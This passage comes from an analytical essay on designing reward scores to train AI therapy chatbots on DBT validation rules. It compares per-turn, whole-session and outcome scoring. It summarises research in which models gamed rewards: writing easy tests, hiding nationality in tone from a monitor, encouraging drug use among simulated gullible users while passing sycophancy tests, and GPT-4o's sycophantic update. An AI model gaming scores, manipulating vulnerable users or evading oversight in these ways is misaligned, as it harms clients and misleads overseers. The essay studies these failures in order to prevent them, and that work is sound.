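The trial didn't test the balance between validation and change, but the chatbot's instructions contain a simple version of it: "Acknowledge confusion or distress before guiding the student." This order is fixed, whereas under Linehan's rules the amount of validation depends on the client's state. The chatbot is also instructed to mark the session for stopping if a student expresses a clear intention to harm herself, so it never has to alternate between validation and requests in a suicidal crisis. One student complained that the chatbot kept pushing the steps forward and said, "A therapist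 might pause with me instead."

A student who used the general chatbot praised it for acknowledging her emotions and then giving her concrete methods such as breathing. It had no DBT instructions, so a chatbot can apparently make both validation and change moves without them.

### Rating whole sessions

A program that rated complete sessions could do some of the work of DBT's trained observers. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, had three language models read full transcripts of real sessions and rate how faithfully the therapists followed a treatment protocol. The ratings improved when the models had to work from the evidence in the transcript before scoring. In a separate randomized trial, the system reliably distinguished CBT sessions from other sessions. It also writes feedback that therapists can learn from.

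Distinguishing CBT from another treatment is easier than distinguishing a good CBT session from a mediocre one. Software for DBT would need to make the harder kind of distinction, because well-trained therapists' adherence scores can fall close together on either side of the passing mark.

### Where irreverence fits

The systems described here cover Linehan's distinctions very unevenly:

| DBT distinction | Closest automatic measure | What the measure misses |
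|---|---|---|
| Validating or not | Pang and colleagues' classifier | Whether the reply is true, and validation by deed |
| The six levels | Chiu and colleagues' reflection and normalizing categories | Most of the difference between levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| When to validate | MEGUMI | The client's history, and what validation would reward |
| Problem solving | Chiu and colleagues' classifier | Whether it is the right solution for this client |
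| Adherence | Pillai and colleagues' ratings | DBT's own items, since the ratings were tested on CBT |
| Irreverence and confrontation | No category in any of these systems | |

Confrontation looks like the easier of the two gaps to fill, because the DBT checklist already separates blunt from tentative wording, and a program could learn that difference.

To detect irreverence, software would have to read the turns before a remark to see whether the client was stuck, and the turns after it to see whether the remark helped. The checklist scores can't be used to label individual remarks, because raters score irreverence only once for the whole session. Raters would have to go back to the recordings and mark each remark.

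## Scoring an AI therapist's turns by the DBT rules

To train a model on DBT's rules one reply at a time, developers need to score every reply. Existing detectors can identify whether a reply sounds validating. Applying Linehan's rules is harder because it requires judging whether validation was right for this client at this moment, which is seldom possible from the reply alone.

### What a scorer has to see

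The scorer could be a person or a second model. The table shows where the scorer would find the facts each rule depends on. The "turn" column covers the reply and the client message it answers.

| Rule | Turn | Session so far | Client's history | Agreed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate more early in therapy | How much the reply validates and asks | | Number of sessions | |
| Validate more under stress | Distress she mentions | Distress she mentioned earlier | Diary cards, her usual level | |
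| Validate more on sensitive topics | The topic | | Her past reactions to it | |
| Validate more when she withdraws | A short or flat answer | Whether she was talking more before | What her silence has meant before | |
| Stop and validate when she is nearly overwhelmed | What she says about her state | Rising distress | Her early signs | |
| Return to change when validation lands | Whether she adds something | The request she balked at | | What to return to |
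| Alternate quickly when suicide is a near risk | Her intentions and means | Whether the therapist has asked | Past attempts | |
| Don't reward harmful behavior | The behavior, if she mentions it | Whether it has just happened | What usually follows it | What she has agreed to stop |
| Validate small progress | What she did | | What she could do before | What counts as progress |
| Wait 24 hours after self-harm | | Whether she has reported any | When it last happened | What she agreed about contact |

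A scorer can sometimes apply two of these rules from the client's latest message alone. If she types that she can't think or breathe, or that she has the pills in her hand, the scorer already knows what the reply has to do. But nine of the ten rules have an entry under history, and without that history a scorer would often be guessing. The 24-hour rule determines whether the therapist should answer at all, so it can't help rank one reply against another.

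The goals have to be the client's own, because the score will reward pressure toward whatever goals the developers enter. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, have called it unethical to use the method to sell products or to get people to do things that benefit the provider. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, asked five language models, all now old, for help using it to sell things. For neutral products such as diamonds and books, every reply explained how. One of them, GPT-4o, had answered 95 percent of the questions correctly on a test of motivational interviewing. A company could misuse a DBT score in the same way by entering "renews her subscription" as a goal.

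### A score for a single reply

Developers can give every reply its own score without making the scorer judge that reply in isolation. These are the two options:

judged from the turn alone: score = f(reply, client's message)

scored per turn, in context: score = f(reply, client's message, session so far, history, agreed goals)

Both produce one number per reply, but only the second can apply most of the rules in the table. An invented formula shows how it might work:

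score = v + 2p − 2 × max(0, n × p − v) − 2 × k × c

- v is how much the reply validates the client, from 0 to 2, counting only validation that is true of her
- p is how hard the reply presses her toward a goal she has agreed to, from 0 to 2
- n is how much validation she needs today for each unit of pressure
- c is how much of the reply's comfort goes to a behavior that she and the therapist have agreed to reduce, from 0 to 2
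- k is how far comfort keeps that behavior going, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely)

The first two terms give credit for validation and for pressure. The third applies the validation-to-change ratio by subtracting points if the reply presses harder than its validation supports. The last applies the contingency rule. The scorer has to work out n and k from the session and the client's history, since the reply doesn't contain them. No clinic uses this formula, nobody has tested it, and the weights of 2 are arbitrary.

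### The same message from two clients

Suppose two clients each write, "I didn't do the diary card. There's no point. Nothing works." Both have tried several treatments that didn't help, so a therapist can truthfully tell either one that her hopelessness makes sense.

The first client is in her second session and has given only short answers all day. Nothing suggests that comfort is prolonging her hopelessness. She needs a lot of validation before she can bear a request, so n is 2 and k is 0.

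The second client has seen the same therapist for two years. Chain analyses show that she tends to say "nothing works" when a task is due. The therapist has usually consoled her and dropped the task, and she now says it more often. She trusts him and takes blunt requests well, so n is 0.5 and k is 1.

The therapist could reply in one of three ways:

- **Comfort only:** "You've tried so many things and you're still hurting. Of course it feels pointless. Let's leave the card today."
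- **Pressure only:** "We can't plan anything without the card. Let's fill in the whole week now."
- **Validation, then a request:** "You've tried so many things and you're still hurting, so of course another form looks pointless. Could we fill in just yesterday, together?"

| Reply | v | p | c | Score for the new client | Score for the long-standing client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
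| Pressure only | 0 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Validation, then a request | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The two clients say the same words and the therapist's replies are the same, but the scores differ. For the new client, the reply that only applies pressure earns 4 points for its request and loses 8 because it offers none of the four units of validation she would need to bear it. For the long-standing client, the same reply loses only 2. The reply that only offers comfort is second best for the new client. It is the worst for the long-standing client because she has learned to get comfort by giving up.

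Pressure alone scores highest with the long-standing client only because the other replies are poor. A better reply would be, "You came in today even though you think it's pointless. Get the card out and we'll do the whole week." It validates her for coming and gives no comfort for giving up, so v is 1, p is 2 and c is 0. It scores 5 with her and −1 with the new client, who isn't ready for so large a request.

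A scorer who judged from the turn alone would have to give each reply the same score for both clients. If the two kinds of client were equally common, the best estimate would be the average of the reply's scores for the two, which is 0 for comfort, −1 for pressure, and 2 for each of the other two replies. A model trained on those averages might offer everyone validation and a small request, which would score 4 with one client and 0 with the other. If it could choose its reply based on each client's history, it would score 4 and 5.

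### What models learn from clients' approval

This formula does not depend on whether the client liked the reply. User ratings are the most likely alternative to an expert score because companies can collect them almost for free, and researchers have tested what models learn from them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In their therapy setting, a user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and makes clear that they want to give in. The simulated users gave good ratings to replies that supported giving in. Within a few rounds of training, an initially safe model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

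The researchers then had only 2 percent of users rate replies this way, and hinted in those users' background that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Each of these therapy conversations was a single exchange, so scoring one reply at a time gave no protection against a bad score. The model had also identified the vulnerable users from their background, and a DBT score depends on a model having that kind of information. An expert scorer reduces this danger because the client no longer gives the score. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that most annotators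 share.

The researchers had instructed these simulated users to reward bad advice, but a milder form of the problem appeared in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

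In Linehan's terms, the updated model was validating the invalid. Adding an expert score wouldn't prevent this if developers also gave users' ratings enough weight. Suppose the long-standing client would rate the comforting reply 9 out of 10 and give the request to do the whole week a 3. The invented formula gives those replies −2 and 5. If developers multiplied her rating by a weight and added it to the formula's score, the comforting reply would score higher at any weight above about 1.2.

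In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would probably help, but a client can be satisfied for a long time with a treatment that isn't working. In the trial with heroin-dependent women, the whole validation group stayed for the year even though their opiate use rose.

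### Letting the expert supply the foresight

Some good replies make the next few minutes worse. If a therapist asks about the missing card, the client may be annoyed until the chain analysis turns up something useful. Developers usually teach a model to accept such costs by also giving each reply credit for the scores that come after it:

ordinary credit for reply i = score of reply i + scores of all later replies

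This works if the later scores are accurate, but it also rewards every other way of raising them. Under the invented formula, a model loses points for comforting a client about self-harm when the comfort keeps the self-harm going. It can't lose those points if she never mentions self-harm, so with ordinary credit it could learn to steer her away from the subject early in the session, using replies that each look harmless.

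Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval:

MONA credit for reply i = immediate score of reply i + an overseer's estimate of how much reply i will help later

The model gets no reward for anything that happens after its reply. It can still learn to act for later benefits, but only those the overseer can foresee. In therapy, the overseer would be a DBT expert, who would approve of asking about the missing card and disapprove of changing the subject.

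In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program, which earned credit if it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests. Its training score rose, but its programs did badly on separate, more demanding tests. With MONA, the model had a lower training score but wrote better programs, even though the researchers scored each step the same way under both methods.

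In a second experiment, which is closer to conversation, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and they penalized the model for mentioning it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. MONA prevented this. An AI therapist could adjust its tone in the same way to prepare a client for a later request, and a scorer who checked each reply for forbidden content wouldn't notice.

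The hidden signals came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. Scoring a DBT reply only after seeing how the client reacted could similarly bring back the incentive to steer her. But some of DBT's own standards depend on the client's reaction. The adherence checklist gives the point for irreverence to an unexpected remark that helps the client get unstuck. Under MONA, a scorer would have to judge whether the remark was likely to help, given what the therapist knew at the time. A remark that was likely to help would keep its points even if it happened to go badly.

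The drawback is that training would never correct an expert's mistaken forecast. If one of Linehan's rules is wrong, a model trained this way will follow it until researchers change the rule. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy forecasts could produce good behavior if the model also got credit for what happened over the next several steps, but more steps also made cheating more likely. They tested this in a simple grid world where a program pushes blocks into a hole, so it is weak evidence about therapy.

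MONA also doesn't prevent a model from gaming a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as their example of a problem it can't fix, and note that a model still gains by misleading the overseer about that reply. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. In DBT that may be more than one reply, since validating a client, waiting for her answer and returning to the request takes at least two.

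### Ways to raise the score without helping

The simplest way to game a DBT score is to use stock phrases. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes models that get high scores by following the scoring rules while producing content with no clinical meaning. The paper combines several scores to make this harder. But one of them measures how similar the therapist's reply is to the client's message, so a reply that repeated the message word for word would get the highest score.

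A DBT scorer could give no credit for validation that doesn't mention a fact about the client. The model might then learn to mention one in every reply. For example, if a client once mentioned her father's temper, the model might bring it up whenever she is late. The scorer would have to check whether the fact explains the reaction being validated, which is the same judgment that made level 4 validation hard to score.

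A model could also meet the validation-to-change ratio by formula. If it learned that two units of validation justify one small request, it could write a sympathetic sentence and a modest request every time. Each reply might score well with a new client, but by the tenth reply she would know that sympathy meant a request was coming.

The scoring system in *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) includes a simple version of Linehan's advice to wait until the client feels validated. It gives a counseling model 0.5 points for moving forward a stage in the counseling process, or 2.5 points if the client's emotional value is above 70, and it penalizes departures from the process. Linehan would probably agree that pressing a client is safer when she feels better. But the threshold is the same for everyone, so the system would treat a client who hides her distress well as ready to move on. The score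 also depends on how the client's emotions change, which rewards the model for managing her mood, the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

Bluntness without warmth is harder to catch because each blunt reply can be right on its own. In the invented formula, pressure alone earns 2 points with the long-standing client. Ten such replies in a row would earn 20, though she accepts bluntness only because of two years of kindness. The scorer could raise n by 0.5 after each blunt reply, so the second would earn 0 and the third −2. MONA would not penalize the model for the first reply's effect on later ones unless the expert's estimate included it.

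The formula can also give wrong scores when the scorer misjudges n or k. Suppose the new client seems cheerful but is hiding distress, so the scorer sets n at 0.5 when it should be 2. The request to fill in the whole week then scores 5 instead of −1. If this happened often, training would teach the model to push hardest with clients who hide their distress.

Errors about k are just as serious. With the long-standing client, pressure alone beats validation plus a small request only if k is above 0.5, so the scorer has to decide whether comfort accounts for more than half of her giving up. Even a long series of chain analyses might not settle the question. A scorer who found her tiresome might too readily settle on a high k, just as an irritated therapist may convince himself that she needs irreverence.

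The parts of therapy closest to Linehan's timing rules seem to be among the hardest to rate consistently. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed clinicians rated simulated CBT sessions on 11 skills. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, they agreed fairly well about pacing (0.72) and homework (0.70), but less well about understanding the client (0.44) and interpersonal effectiveness (0.37). Only about 23 sessions had ratings from both. In Pang and colleagues' study, judges deciding when a validating reply was due also agreed only moderately.

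The four counselors in *Beyond Compliance* (2026) agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.73. They scored three candidate replies at every turn from 0 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1 and trained a model on them. Having experts score every turn is therefore practical. But the model was learning to play a difficult client, and the counselors were judging whether that client was realistic, which may be easier than judging what a real client needs next.

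A second model could check the scorer's reasoning. In Pillai and colleagues' system for rating whole sessions, one model rates the transcript and another, without scoring the session itself, writes a two-sentence criticism of any loose use of the scoring guide, missed evidence or overconfidence. The first model can then revise its rating. For a DBT score, the critic could prompt the scorer to list the episodes showing that comfort keeps the client's giving-up statements going. If there are none, the scorer should lower k.

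### Training on whole sessions

Researchers have already trained therapy models on scores for complete conversations. Huang and colleagues built a program in which a model talks with simulated patients for ten turns, five on each side, and another model then rates the dialogue on a standard scale of CBT skill. They dropped the two skills on which their clinicians agreed least and scored each dialogue as

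score = sum of nine skill ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

The four possible safety failures included missing a crisis and giving medical advice. The training procedure applied the result to every reply in the dialogue.

Clinicians then rated 20 dialogues from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which model had produced them. The average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the scale's original range of 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The model also improved with simulated patients that the researchers hadn't used in training, and on the two skills they had left out of the score. Before training, it had often fallen back on general validation.

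Huang and colleagues also tried to fool the rating model. Adding CBT terms to a conversation or making the replies longer didn't raise its ratings, which is encouraging evidence that it doesn't reward stock phrases. But they tested only these two tricks, and a model in training would produce thousands of variations, some of which might raise the ratings.

The scoring gives too little weight to safety. It subtracts 0.1 points for missing a crisis but adds 0.17 for a one-point improvement on a single skill. Even this small penalty helped, as the rate of safety failures was 0.43 without it and 0.13 with it. But clinicians found that the trained model mishandled a crisis in 20 percent of dialogues, down from 50 percent. DBT puts life-threatening behavior above everything else, so a DBT score would need a stricter rule, such as giving the lowest possible score to any reply that ignores a stated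 intention to die.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues used a similar method for first interviews with psychiatric patients in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026). A model interviewed simulated patients, and a second model graded the transcripts against a clinical scoring guide. To check the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 pairs of text conversations, one with the trained model and one with the same model before training. Another 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which was which, and scored the trained model higher in 76.7 percent of the pairs.

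This is better evidence than a simulated patient can provide, but part of the gain may have come from longer conversations. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per conversation, and the untrained one took 8. A longer interview covers more of the questions on a scoring guide. The trained model improved clearly on all but one of the 18 clinical skills that the independent psychiatrists rated, and the exception was fostering the relationship. The psychiatrists who played the patients did notice better rapport, so the evidence on the relationship is mixed.

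Many of the remaining safety failures were omissions. In conversations designed to provoke unsafe behavior, the trained model underestimated the urgency of a danger 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent before training. Schmidgall and colleagues note that a filter can't catch a question the model never asked. A scorer judging the finished session can count a missing question, but a scorer judging a single turn can do so only by comparing the reply with what the moment called for. It would be hard to say at which of 60 turns the model should have asked about pills.

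The two methods, and scoring by what happens to the client later, fail in different ways:

| | Per turn, in context | Whole session | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer judges | One reply | All the replies together | How the client is doing months later |
| Share of the score due to one reply, if all matter equally | All of it | 1 in 5 for Huang and colleagues, about 1 in 60 for Schmidgall and colleagues | About 1 in 2,000 for a year of DBT |
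| What it can miss | Patterns that build up over many replies | Which reply went wrong | Harm, until it has happened |
| How a model could game it | Stock phrases and fixed formulas | Covering every item on the list | Getting clients to report less harm |

A model trained on later outcomes could game them, because researchers often learn about self-harm and drug use from clients' own reports, which were less accurate in the validation group of the heroin trial. The model could score well if clients hid self-harm or drug use because they didn't want to disappoint it.

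Scoring by outcome would still be the best check on the other two, because it measures what the treatment is meant to achieve. *PRMB* (2026), which tests scoring models for CBT conversations, says that little work has systematically evaluated whether such models capture the long-term goals of therapy.

### A study to compare the scores

Researchers could start with recordings of human therapists, which would put no client at risk. Trained observers have already rated the adherence of 1,262 sessions from six DBT trials. If the recordings still exist, experts could score ten replies from each session in context, about 12,600 in all, reading the session up to that point and the client's records. The researchers would then estimate

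later suicide attempts = a + b × session adherence + d × average reply score + the client's earlier condition

If d is close to zero, scoring individual replies adds little to what the session rating already predicts. If higher reply scores predict fewer attempts, the result would support training on them, but it wouldn't prove that the replies prevented attempts, because therapists adjust what they say to how their clients are doing.

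In the second stage, developers would train three versions of the same model. One would learn from scores given to each turn on its own, another from scores given to each turn in context, and the third from adherence ratings of whole sessions. All three should use the same number of hours of expert time, so that none does better only because it used more. The simulated clients would need hidden histories like those of the two clients above, so that comfort makes one give up more often and the other less often.

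DBT therapists would then play clients for all three models, as the psychiatrists did for Schmidgall and colleagues. They would work in matched pairs, playing clients who send the same opening messages but have different records. Other DBT experts, not knowing which model was which, would say how they would have answered each client. The researchers could count how often a model changed its reply when the experts changed theirs. A model that had learned only a formula would give both clients much the same answer. The conversations should have a fixed length, so that no model does better just by talking longer.

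The researchers should also compare the model's per-turn training scores with experts' blind ratings of its complete sessions. If the scores kept rising while the ratings leveled off or fell, the model would probably be gaming the score. Developers should then stop training, and the stage at which the two diverged would be a useful result.

It would make sense to involve clients only after that, and at first a therapist should approve everything the model writes. The model could draft coaching messages between sessions, with each client randomly assigned to one version of it. The first outcome measured could be how often clients use their skills, because Barnicot and colleagues found that clients who used them more harmed themselves less during the same period and were less likely to drop out over the next two months.

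Such a trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people needed per group ≈ 16 / (expected difference in standard deviations)²

so detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 178 people per group, or 534 for three versions. That is nearly twice the 288 patients in the six DBT trials combined. Suicide attempts are rarer than changes in skills use, and a trial that measured them would probably have to be larger still.

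Clients in all three groups should also fill in an anonymous questionnaire about harm, such as the Negative Effects Questionnaire.
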